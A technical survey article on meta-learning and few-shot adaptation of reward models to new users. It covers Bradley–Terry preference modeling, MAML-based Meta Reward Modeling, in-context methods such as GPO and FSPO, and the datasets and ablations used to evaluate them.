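# Meta-Learning and Few-Shot Adaptation of Reward Models to New Users

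## Predicting the choices of a person the model has never met

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use it in place of human judges when they train language models. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of responses, the reward model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

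Most reward models score responses the same way for every user. More recent research tries to fit the scores to individuals, especially new users, who are absent from the training data and supply a few judgments before the model must predict the rest. Few people will answer hundreds of questions to set up a chatbot, so the model has to learn a lot from each judgment. Meta-learning is one way to do this. It uses data from many earlier users to train the adaptation process itself, so that a handful of examples from a new user can improve the model's predictions for that person.

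### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

The basic unit of data is the comparison: one judgment by a user that, for a given prompt, one response is better than another. To get from comparisons to scores, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

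The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on this difference. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

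The training loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 lower. Minimizing the sum of this loss over everyone's comparisons, without tracking who made each one, produces a shared reward model, which is the same for all users and does not adapt to any of them.

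### What a shared model does with disagreement

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. If a system that cannot tell people apart always gives the majority's answer, 49% of users get the one they like less every time. If it instead gives each answer as often as people prefer it, every user gets the one they like less about half the time.

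When 51% of people prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.51, which means a gap of 0.04 between the two scores. The model therefore scores the answers almost equally, even though there may be no one in the population who is indifferent between them. More data of the same kind will not help, because it will only confirm the 51%.

Barreto and colleagues illustrate the potential gain with a game. A player who must pick an answer before learning who the user is can do no better than the majority share, here 51%. A player who first learns who the user is, and knows that person's tastes, can pick their favorite. If everyone has a firm opinion, the second player is always right. If instead every user picks the first answer 51% of the time, knowing the user doesn't help. The pooled data look identical in both cases, and only a record of who made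 each comparison can distinguish them. Personalization therefore needs rater identifiers, which can be anonymous, and it helps only where people differ in a stable way.

When the split is less even, a shared reward model favors the majority. Poddar and colleagues trained a single reward function on simulated annotators who wanted a robot to go to different places. It averaged their goals, and where one group was larger, it settled on that group's preference. A shared model can still learn some differences between people indirectly, because people ask about different things. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that training on pooled data may teach a model what style suits each kind of prompt, and so help it serve the people who tend to write those prompts. This doesn't help when two people ask the same question but want different answers.

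### Each user as a small learning task

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each user as a separate learning task with its own small dataset, which they split into a support set and a query set. In the inner loop, the model adapts to the comparisons in one user's support set. It is then tested on the query set, which holds other comparisons from the same user. The outer loop runs across the training users and adjusts what they share so that the inner loop gives better results on the query sets. This two-loop scheme comes from MAML, a general meta-learning method. During training, a tenth of each user's comparisons go into the support set and the rest into the query set. For a new user, the model runs only the inner loop, using whatever comparisons the person has supplied as the support set, and is tested on the query set.

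The usual measure is accuracy per user, the share of a person's query comparisons in which the adapted model gives the chosen response the higher reward. Cai and colleagues then average over users, so that a person with ten comparisons counts as much as one with a thousand. Others pool all the test comparisons and compute one overall share. Either way, a model that knows nothing about the user or about good writing would score 50%, the same as a coin toss. Over 20 query comparisons, pure guessing will often land 11 points above or below 50%, so a single user's score means little unless it is based on many comparisons.

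A reward model trained only on a new person's choices overfits when there are few of them. Suppose the person has made five comparisons. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical reward model, in which a language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Each comparison puts one condition on the weights, which is that the chosen response must get the higher reward. Five conditions barely restrict a thousand or more weights. Unless the five pairs are redundant in a very particular way, some setting of the weights reproduces all five choices, and another reproduces all five reversed. A perfect fit to the support set is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about the person. If the preferred answers were longer, they may also have been friendlier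 and had more bullet points, and the five examples don't show which of these mattered. Training the whole network instead of only the last layer makes the overfitting worse.

A reward model can learn from many training users how people tend to differ. Barreto and colleagues write the reward of user h as r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩, where φ is a short list of features of the response y to the prompt x, shared by all users, and w_h is how much user h values each feature. They learn φ from many raters. For a new user, they keep φ fixed and fit only w_h by logistic regression, a standard problem with no misleading local solutions. Cai and colleagues use two shared functions in their main experiments, so they need to estimate only two numbers from a new user's comparisons instead of thousands.

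The model can represent a new mixture of familiar tastes, but it may have no feature for a taste that no training user showed. A small support set also limits what the model can learn about a user. Five either-or answers can distinguish at most 32 kinds of user, and fewer if everybody agrees on some of the questions.

### New prompts and new people

A personalized model may predict a known user's choices on prompts it has not seen, or it may predict the choices of someone who took no part in training. Barreto and colleagues call these intra-user and inter-user generalization, and success at the first does not imply success at the second. For example, the system in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) stores a learned vector for every known user but gives a new user a generic vector that reflects what the training users have in common, so it behaves like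 a shared model for that person. Published tests often cover only known users. Barreto and colleagues observe that Poddar and colleagues had tested their method only on known users, although it could in principle serve new ones.

Methods that adapt to new users differ in where they put the information from the support set. Gradient-based methods take a few gradient steps on the user's comparisons, starting from weights that the outer loop chose for this purpose. In-context conditioning leaves the weights unchanged and adds the labeled comparisons to the model's input. Fast-weight methods overwrite a small set of network weights for each user at prediction time, during a forward pass and without a backward pass. Amortized encoders are separate networks that turn a set of comparisons into a user code in one pass. The code is a vector, or a distribution over vectors, that the reward model takes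 as an extra input.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in this literature, and they differ a good deal in what they mean by a user.

| Dataset | Who the "users" are | How many | Comparisons from each | Real people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Crowdworkers talking with language models | 1,500; 1,287 after filtering by Cai and colleagues | Up to about 45 on average | Yes |
| Reddit TLDR | Annotators judging summaries of Reddit posts | 40 after the same authors' filtering | About 3,750 | Yes |
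| UltraFeedback-P (UF-P-2, UF-P-4) | Rules that follow one quality score | 2 or 4 types | Nearly 4,000 per type in the training data of Wang and colleagues | No |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixtures of ten reward models | As many as the researcher wants | 50 per past user in the original experiments | No |

PRISM most closely resembles real chatbot use. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited people born in 75 countries and asked each to have six conversations: two on anything, two touching on their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of the 21 models responded to each opening prompt. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they did not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to rate at every turn. Researchers turn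 these ratings into comparisons by pairing responses from the same turn, which gives about 45 comparisons per person if every pair is counted.

In their PRISM experiments, Cai and colleagues keep half of each person's data for testing, which leaves about three conversations from each new user for adapting the model. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them will hardly ever have judged the same pair of responses. A model therefore has to infer that they disagree without observing it directly.

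Reddit TLDR, by contrast, has few people but many judgments from each. An annotator sees a post and two candidate summaries and picks one. To imitate scarce feedback, Cai and colleagues cut the training data to 100 or 150 comparisons per known user and give the model 50 from each new user. Half of the 40 annotators serve as new users, leaving only 20 from whom the model can learn how people differ.

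Poddar and colleagues built UF-P from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one who always prefers the response scored as more helpful and one who always prefers the response scored as more honest. UF-P-4 adds a type for instruction following and another for truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all types agreed or had no preference. The two types in UF-P-2 disagree on the remaining pairs, so if both types are equally common, no model shared by all users can exceed 50% accuracy.

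*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) counts each sampled set of UF-P comparisons as one user, so its many nominal users are of only two or four types. In Wang and colleagues' version, the test users are of the same types as the training users and only the prompts are new, so the task is to recognize from four comparisons which of a few known types is answering. Versions of UF-P also differ between papers. A shared model scores about 50% on UF-P-2 in Wang and colleagues' experiments and about 62% in Kim and Kim's, so the two papers cannot both have balanced the two types on opposed pairs.

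*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) allows for much more variety among users. It contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from strong language models, and ten existing reward models scored every response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and its reward for a response is the weighted sum of the ten scores. The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter. When the parameter is low, each user mostly follows one of the ten reward models, and as it rises, the users come to agree. The original experiments drew 10,000 past users and 1,000 new ones. Wang and colleagues use 100 training users and 20 new ones, but they report a single accuracy for both groups, and half of the test comparisons come from users the model was trained on.

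Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to give a faithful picture of human behavior, and there is evidence that the difference between simulated and real users matters. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to compare four models, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from a profile. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the models, but it matched participants' individual judgments far less often than people agree with themselves. Those simulators were prompted language models, while the users in UF-P and PersonalLLM are formulas, so the finding applies to them only partly. Still, a personalized reward model has to predict individual judgments, and formula users make this easier in one respect because their choices are perfectly consistent. A perfect model could score 100% on them, but the ceiling is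 lower for real people, who do not always make the same choice twice.

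## Learning a starting point that a few gradient steps can personalize

Gradient descent trains a neural network in small steps. Each step computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. A developer can personalize a reward model by running a few of these steps on a new user's comparisons. Many settings of the weights fit those comparisons, and because a few small steps change the weights only slightly, the model ends up with one close to where it started.

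Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML learns starting weights that work well on a new task after one or two gradient steps. It is "model-agnostic" because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, and it adds no extra parts to the model.

The simplest experiment in the MAML paper used sine curves. Each task was to reproduce a curve with its own height and horizontal shift from a few points. One network was trained in the ordinary way on many curves at once. Its training examples conflicted because different curves give different outputs for the same input, and it overfitted badly when it was then trained on five points from a new curve. A network trained with MAML adapted well to five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it could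 predict the shape of the curve in the other half. When a developer pools comparisons from users who disagree about the same response, the training examples conflict in much the same way.

Finn and colleagues also tested MAML on photographs. They gave the network one example from each of five new categories, then had it sort more images into those categories, a task where guessing would score 20%. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning reached 29% accuracy, and MAML reached 49%.

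### The inner step and the outer step

Let w0 stand for the starting weights of a reward model, which all users share. The inner step for one user is

w = w0 − α ∇L_support(w0)

where L_support is the Bradley–Terry loss on the user's support set, ∇L_support(w0) is its gradient at the starting weights, and α is the step size. The outer step then adjusts the starting weights, using the query sets of a batch of users:

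w0 ← w0 − β ∇ Σ L_query(w)

Here β is a second step size, and the sum runs over the users in the batch, each with their own adapted weights w. The loss is evaluated at the adapted weights, but the gradient is with respect to w0, because the outer step changes w0.

Ordinary training of a shared reward model lowers the loss at w0 itself. MAML lowers the loss after adaptation, so w0 can be a mediocre reward model until it is adapted to a user. This matters when judging whether a gain in accuracy comes from adaptation.

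### One user, one comparison

Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of two features, conciseness and warmth, and the learned starting weights are w0 = (0.5, 0). Before adapting to a user, the model gives concise responses higher rewards and ignores warmth. A new user then compares two responses and picks the one that is less concise by 1 and warmer by 1, so the feature difference, chosen minus rejected, is d = (−1, 1).

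At the starting weights, the chosen response's reward is 0.5 lower than the other's, so the model gave this choice a probability of σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is −(1 − 0.38) × d. With a step size of 1, the inner step therefore adds 0.62 × d to the weights:

w = (0.5, 0) + 0.62 × (−1, 1) = (−0.12, 0.62)

The adapted model rewards warmth and slightly penalizes conciseness. Both weights moved by the same amount because a single comparison cannot show whether the user liked the warmth or disliked the brevity. The multiplier, 0.62, is the probability the model had assigned to the option the user rejected. The weights would have moved less if the model had assigned a higher probability to the user's choice.

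In a query comparison, one response is less concise than the other by 1 and warmer by only 0.5. Before adaptation, the model predicts a 38% chance that the user will choose this response. After adaptation, its reward is about 0.43 higher than the other's, and the chance rises to 61%. If the user chooses it, the query loss is 0.50, down from 0.97 at the starting weights.

### The second-derivative term

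The outer step needs to know how the query loss would change if the starting weights were slightly different. By the chain rule, if w0 shifts by a small amount δ, the adapted weights shift by (I − αH)δ. I is the identity matrix, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss at w0. Second derivatives come in because the inner step contains a gradient, and that gradient also changes when w0 moves. The outer gradient for one user is therefore

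(I − αH) ∇L_query(w)

In the example, H is 0.235 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so I − αH has rows (0.765, 0.235) and (0.235, 0.765). The gradient of the query loss at the adapted weights is (0.39, −0.20), and multiplying it by I − αH gives (0.25, −0.06). With β = 0.1, the outer step moves the starting weights from (0.5, 0) to about (0.475, 0.006). Adaptation to the next user therefore starts from a model that gives conciseness slightly less weight.

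The factor corrects for what the inner step would have done anyway. If the starting weights were already further along d, toward warmth and away from conciseness, the model would have given the user's choice a higher probability and the inner step would have been shorter, so only 53% of the shift remains in the adapted weights. Raising or lowering both weights equally does not change the predicted probability for the support comparison, so the inner step stays the same and the whole shift remains. MAML therefore moves the starting point most freely in directions that the user's own comparisons give no information about.

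Each inner step adds one such factor, and the program has to work back through all of them. The first-order version of MAML drops these factors and uses ∇L_query(w) unchanged. In the example, this would move the starting weights to (0.461, 0.020), changing each weight in the same direction as the full calculation but by more.

The shortcut barely changes accuracy. On the photographs, Finn and colleagues measured 48.1% with it and 48.7% without it when the network had one example per category, and 63.2% and 63.1% with five examples. It sped up the network's computation by roughly a third. They suggested that the second derivatives are usually close to zero because the type of network they used behaves almost linearly over short distances. That explanation only partly applies to reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss is curved even when the reward is a plain weighted sum, as it is here.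 But a small step size also makes the second derivatives matter little. With α = 0.001 instead of 1, the factor in the example would change the gradient by less than 0.1%.

### From robot tasks to people

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) applied MAML to reward models that learn from comparisons. Each task was a robot behavior, such as closing a window or pushing a block to a spot, with its own reward function. Each comparison was a choice between two short clips of a simulated robot. The model added up the rewards it predicted for each moment of a clip and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the two totals.

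The training data came from ten kinds of task, each in 25 variants. For every variant, a program labeled 6,000 comparisons using the task's true reward, for a total of 1.5 million. The test used six kinds of task that were not in the training data. As a robot practiced a new task, the system asked for comparisons in small batches. After each batch, it reset the reward model to the learned starting weights and adapted it again on all the comparisons collected so far. Adaptation took up to 40 gradient steps and stopped once the model fitted 95% of the comparisons. If 40 steps were not enough, the system switched to ordinary training.

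Hejna and Sadigh compared their system's efficiency with that of PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns the reward for each task from scratch. They gave their system a twentieth of PEBBLE's original feedback, or 200 to 2,500 comparisons depending on the task. The robot succeeded nearly every time on almost all of the six tasks, and on all but one it did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE could not learn a meaningful behavior from the smaller amount of feedback. The reduction in feedback applies only to the new task. The system also used 1.5 million earlier comparisons, which required no human effort only because a program could label them.

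One variant started from the same learned weights but kept training after each batch without resetting to them. It generally beat PEBBLE but fell short of the full method, so the learned starting point helped by itself, and returning to it for each round of adaptation helped further.

People could then supply the comparisons. One expert answered 36 to 100 for each of four tasks, taking roughly 20 minutes to an hour per task. On one of the simplest tasks, moving a jointed arm to a target, four people gave 48 comparisons each, and the meta-learned reward model led to better behavior than PEBBLE for all four. Results held up as long as a person's answers agreed with the true reward at least 75% of the time. On a door-closing task, though, PEBBLE also made real progress, because the robot could slam its arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh cite this task as a case where the earlier training constrained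 the reward model too much. They also expect a model trained from scratch to do better on a task very different from the training tasks.

MAML can probably do less for chatbot users than these savings suggest. Opening a drawer and closing a window need different rewards, so a robot with a single reward for both would fail at one. But two people judging the same pair of chatbot responses often agree because one response is better. A shared reward model already captures this agreement, so adaptation has less to add.

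### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues call their method, released in January 2026, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). It runs on top of Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model built from a language model with eight billion parameters. Skywork-Reward turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and its own weights never change. A user's reward has the same form as in Barreto and colleagues' model, with two shared functions of the embedding, called base reward functions:

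r(x, y) = w1 φ1(x, y) + w2 φ2(x, y)

The inner loop changes only the two weights. The outer loop changes both their starting values and the base functions, so the method jointly learns what users have in common and where to start adapting to each one. In the configuration that Cai and colleagues published with their code, the base functions have 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 weights in total, so the trainable part of MRM is tiny compared with a language model.

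During training, the system takes two users at a time. For each user, it makes one inner step on the support set and computes the loss on the query set, which is nine times larger. It then combines the two losses, giving more weight to the user whose preferences the adapted model predicts worse, and takes an outer step. Both loops use Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Their learning rate is 0.001 for PRISM and 0.005 for Reddit TLDR.

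When each user has two weights, only the ratio of the weights and their signs affect which response wins, so accuracy depends only on these. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number multiplies every reward by that number and leaves the order of the responses unchanged. For example, weights of (0.5, 0) and (50, 0) give the same winner in every comparison, though the second pair gives much more confident predictions. If the weights are coordinates on a plane, the angle of their direction from the origin is therefore enough to determine how the model ranks responses for that user. The inner step in the worked example turned this direction by about 101 degrees.

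Cai and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, repeating each experiment on 20 random splits of the participants into known and new users. Average accuracy for new users on PRISM was as follows.

| Version of MRM | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% |
| Equal treatment of all users in the outer loop | 64.5% |
| One small network in place of the two base functions | 63.8% |
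| Weights fitted separately for each user, with no meta-learning | 63.1% |

In the third version, both loops update the whole small network. The inner loop therefore adjusts many more than two weights, and the model predicts new users less well. This fits the earlier argument that a few comparisons can support only a few user-specific numbers. Removing meta-learning caused the largest drop in performance, and Cai and colleagues conclude that the learned starting point is the key to personalizing from a few examples.

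### How far the weights move

The ablation supports a narrower conclusion. In the same experiments, a shared reward model using the same kind of embeddings scored 64.2% for new users, so the version without meta-learning did worse than a model with no personalization. Fitting each person's weights separately makes predictions worse when there are few comparisons, and MRM avoids this loss, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the top and bottom rows. The other 0.7 points are MRM's gain over the shared model. They might come from adapting to each user or from something else in the training, such as the extra weight on users whom the model predicts badly.

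The code for *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates a new Adam optimizer for each user. On its first step, Adam divides each weight's gradient by the size of that gradient, so every weight moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, however strong the evidence was. The page for the trained models gives an evaluation command for PRISM that sets a learning rate of 0.001 and a single pass over the user's comparisons. If that pass is one step, as the paper describes, each weight moves by about 0.001. The usage example in the code takes five steps by default, which would move a weight by about 0.005.

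In the worked example, one such step would take the weights from (0.5, 0) to (0.499, 0.001). The predicted chance for the query comparison would rise from 0.3775 to 0.3779 after one step and to 0.3793 after five. Changing the predicted winner would take more than 300 steps. The first step would turn the weight vector by about a tenth of a degree, compared with 101 degrees for the ordinary gradient step of size 1.

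A single step of this kind can also produce at most four different models, because each of the two weights moves up or down by the same amount. The roughly 640 PRISM participants who serve as new users in each experiment would therefore share at most four reward models. If the two starting weights were equal, two of the four outcomes would scale both weights together and leave every ranking unchanged.

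The step could still matter, because its effect depends on the size of the starting weights. Suppose that training made both base functions 500 times larger and the weights 500 times smaller. The starting rewards would be the same. In the worked example, the weights would start at (0.001, 0), and one Adam step would take them to (0, 0.001). The reward would switch from depending only on conciseness to depending only on warmth, and the predicted chance for the query comparison would rise from 0.38 to 0.56. The outer loop trains the weights and the base functions together, so it could find an arrangement in which a tiny step has a large effect. With two users per update, one pass through the training users gives it about 320 updates, enough to move a weight by up to 0.3.

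There is also some evidence that adaptation affects the results. Cai and colleagues found that MRM's accuracy for new users rises as the users supply more comparisons, which could not happen if adaptation never changed any rankings. It is still unclear how much of the 0.7 points comes from adaptation. Measuring accuracy for new users with the starting weights, before any adaptation, would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report that result.

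### The missing control in another setting

Wang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) at LinkedIn ran this test on a different problem in *LiMAML*, using MAML to predict whether a member would tap a phone notification. Each of the tens of millions of members was a task, as each user is in MRM. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen tapped notification higher than a randomly chosen untapped one. The changes below are relative to a network with ordinary training and no adaptation.

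| Training | Before adapting to the member | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline | +0.75% |
| MAML on the whole network | −0.18% | +1.68% |
| MAML on one part of the network (LiMAML) | −0.43% | +1.47% |

These differences are small but well outside the noise, since repeated runs usually varied by less than 0.02%. The networks trained with MAML did slightly worse than the baseline before they adapted and clearly better afterwards, so adaptation must account for all of the gain. Fine-tuning an ordinary network for each member gave 0.75% (top row), a little under half of what MAML achieved on the whole network, and the learned starting point added the rest.

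The third row describes the version LinkedIn deployed. Storing a separate copy of the network for each of a billion members would take too much space, and adapting it at prediction time would take too long. LiMAML instead adapts only a small part of the network, once a day, and stores that part's output as a short vector for each member, which the rest of the network takes as an input. MRM avoids the storage problem by making the personal part so small that it takes almost no space.

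With five inner steps, training took more than three times as long as ordinary training. Wang, Prabhakar and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC when they varied the number of inner steps, so they cut it to one. MRM's use of a single inner step during training is therefore not a weakness in itself, provided that the step is large enough to have an effect.

The gains differed between applications. Treating each sender as a task raised AUC by 10.56% for predicting whether members would send an invitation to a suggested contact. Treating each member as a task raised AUC by only 0.01% for predicting clicks on in-app notifications, while treating each combination of member and notification type as a task raised it by 0.47%. A member may respond differently to job alerts than to birthday reminders, and a single adapted model per member has to average over the two. MRM could have the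 same problem with chatbot users who like brief answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones, because it applies the same two weights to every prompt a person writes.

In a live trial, the tapping model raised the rate at which members responded to notifications by 5.3% among people who had joined in the previous four weeks, none of whom were in its training data. The model for clicks inside the app made no measurable difference to that group. Clicks and taps are far more plentiful than comparisons between chatbot responses, so we can't use these results to predict the control's result for *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)*. The control would be easy to run, because MRM's evaluation command includes a setting for the number of passes over a new user's comparisons, and changing it from 1 to 0 should give the accuracy of the starting weights alone.

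## Conditioning on a user's labeled examples without changing the weights

In-context conditioning puts a user's comparisons in the model's input instead of using them to change its weights. The reward becomes r(x, y | S), where S is the user's support set.

The worked example from the discussion of MAML shows how this can do the job of a gradient step. The new user's choice had the feature difference d = (−1, 1) in conciseness and warmth, and the inner step added 0.62 × d to the starting weights. For a query comparison with the difference q = (−1, 0.5), the adapted model's reward gap was

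w · q = w0 · q + 0.62 × (d · q) = −0.5 + 0.62 × 1.5 = 0.43

The second expression needs only the starting weights, the example and the query, with no adapted weights. The product d · q measures how similar the two comparisons are, so the more similar they are, the more the example shifts the prediction toward the user's earlier choice. With several examples, one gradient step gives a sum of such terms. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are well suited to computing these sums because their attention layers compare each part of the input with the others and combine information according to how well the parts match.

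A trained model may not compute this exact sum, but the sum shows how labels should affect the prediction. If the user had made the opposite choice, d would change sign, the gap would fall to −1.07, and the predicted chance for the query response would be 26% instead of 61%.

The model learns to use the examples by training on many users. As in MAML, the outer loop lowers the loss on each user's query set, but the inner loop is only a forward pass. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box meta-learning because the network learns its own way of adapting instead of using one specified by the designer.

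In-context conditioning needs no second derivatives and no gradient steps for new users, but the user's labels may not affect the model's predictions at all. By contrast, a small enough gradient step on a user's comparisons always makes the model fit them better.

### Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a small transformer to an existing language model. The method, GPO, can adapt to a group of people or to one person. The language model turns each prompt and its response into one embedding by averaging the embeddings of all the words and word pieces in the text. GPO attaches a label to this embedding, a number that measures how much the user or group likes the response. Together they form a single token, the unit of input that a transformer processes. When a label is unknown, GPO puts a zero in its place, and the six-layer transformer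 predicts the missing value.

An attention mask controls which tokens can draw information from which others. In GPO, the labeled examples can attend to one another. A query response can attend to the labeled examples but not to other query responses, so its prediction doesn't depend on what else the model happens to be scoring. The training loss is therefore a sum of separate terms, one for each query response:

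−Σ log p(y_i | x_i, S)

Here x_i is the embedding of a query response and y_i is its true label.

GPO's predictions also do not depend on the order of the examples. GPO omits the position information that a standard transformer adds to each token, and attention computes weighted sums, which are the same in any order. Without positions, separate tokens for responses and labels would not show which label belonged to which response, so GPO puts each response and its label in one token. Zhao and colleagues found that a standard transformer with position information and a left-to-right mask made predictions that scored 2 to 4 points lower than GPO's on a 100-point scale of agreement with the true opinions.

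The GPO experiments used opinion surveys of 22 demographic groups in the United States and, in a separate dataset, 14 countries. A "response" was an answer option for a survey question, and its label was the share of a group that chose it. Given 15 or 20 examples from a new group, GPO predicted the group's other answers better than every alternative tested. Its average lead over the runner-up was 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries. The runner-up for the American groups was a language model fine-tuned to take the same kind of examples as text. In the country experiments, that model needed about 4.7 times as much training time as GPO.

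GPO also did best at predicting individuals' answers to 18 questions on a topic from their answers to 12 others. Adding an embedded description of the group lowered its scores by 1 to 2 points, perhaps because a small transformer trained only on survey data hasn't learned what the descriptions mean.

Zhao and colleagues only sketch a version of GPO for comparisons between long responses, in which each example contains two responses and a label for the preferred one. Wang and colleagues later tested GPO on simulated chatbot users with four comparisons each, and it performed poorly. It scored about 51% on UF-P-2, against 50% for a shared reward model, and 55% to 57% on UF-P-4, against 58% for the shared model. A chatbot response may run to hundreds of words, compared with a few for a survey option, and averaging them all into one embedding may lose the detail that decided the user's choice.

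### Few-shot preference optimization

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) gives a user's labeled examples to a language model as text. The input lists the user's earlier prompts, each with the chosen and the rejected response, and ends with the new prompt. Singh and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and gave it four or eight comparisons per user.

FSPO has no separate reward model. The reward comes from the probabilities that the language model assigns to responses:

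r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and x is the full input, including the user's examples. A response has a high reward if training has made it more likely, so one network both generates and scores responses.

For each query comparison, training minimizes a loss called IPO:

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x))

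With β = 0.1, one of the values Singh and colleagues tried, the target for h is 5, so the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one should rise to about 148 times their value under the frozen copy. The IPO loss rises again once h passes its target, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows. Simulated users choose with perfect consistency, so training on their choices with the Bradley–Terry loss would keep widening the gap.

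Singh and colleagues also had the model first write a description of the user from the examples, then condition its response on both the description and the examples. They trained the description step on pairs of descriptions, treating the one closer in meaning to the user's true description as better. True descriptions existed because the users were personas written by a language model.

The main test, Roleplay, covered everyday questions such as how to spend a weekend or which hobby to take up. GPT-4o received a description of a simulated user and judged whether that user would prefer a method's response or one from the original Llama model, which had no information about the user. Neither the users nor the questions had appeared in training.

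| Method | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's examples in its input | 63.2% |
| Training to imitate chosen responses, with examples | 62.8% |
| IPO training without examples (shared by all users) | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model with the user's true description | 90.9% |

FSPO's win rate is 33 points above the 50% that would mean no improvement. Training a shared model with IPO, without information about the user, accounts for 22 of those points, and conditioning on the user's examples accounts for 10. FSPO needed all eight examples to get the gain from conditioning. With four, its win rate was 72.1%, about the same as the shared model's.

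Training the model to imitate the chosen responses, using the same kind of input, did not improve on plain prompting. This training raises the probability of the chosen response without lowering that of the rejected one, so much of what the model learns may be what any good response looks like. IPO trains on the contrast between the two responses, which can distinguish one user's taste from another's.

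The description step added almost 8 points and nearly closed the gap to the true description, although the generated descriptions can match the true persona quite loosely. In one example from Singh and colleagues, the true persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures. The model described someone who values human connection, nature and personal growth over technology and possessions. This description captured her interest in meeting people but left out travel and added nature, which does not appear in her persona.

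These win rates measure agreement with GPT-4o's predictions of what each persona would prefer. The same judging procedure labeled the training comparisons, so FSPO could have learned the judge's tendencies as well as the users' preferences. In a small study by Singh and colleagues, real people also preferred FSPO's responses.

### Prompting without training

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in their input, so prompting is an obvious alternative that needs no special training. It works well when users differ in a familiar way. In another of FSPO's tests, the simulated users had one of five education levels, from elementary school to expert, and wanted explanations suited to their level. The original Llama model won 92% of comparisons when its input included the user's examples, and FSPO won 98%. With 550 users whose expertise varied by subject, Llama won 81% and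 FSPO won 92%.

Barreto and colleagues tested much stranger preferences. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, including its length, its share of vowels, its share of adverbs and how often neighboring words alliterated. Each simulated user liked or disliked each feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o received ten of a user's comparisons and had to predict the user's choice in another. Both scored about 50%, the same as guessing. A shared reward model scored 63%, and Barreto and colleagues scored 71% with their own method, which weights learned features, using the same ten examples.

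The wording of the input made this test harder than necessary. It instructed the model to act as an "impartial judge" and to be "as objective as possible". It presented the examples as earlier ratings that would help the model understand the task, without mentioning that they came from one person whose tastes the model should copy. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the model followed these instructions and gave its own opinion of which response was better, which would have little to do with vowels or alliteration.

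They also tested a user who always preferred the response with the higher UltraFeedback helpfulness score. Gemini scored 63% without examples and 62% with ten, and GPT-4o scored 64% with ten. With a test set of about 1,000 comparisons, a difference of one or two points is within sampling error. The models did better than chance because their default judgments resembled this user's preferences, and the examples had no measurable effect.

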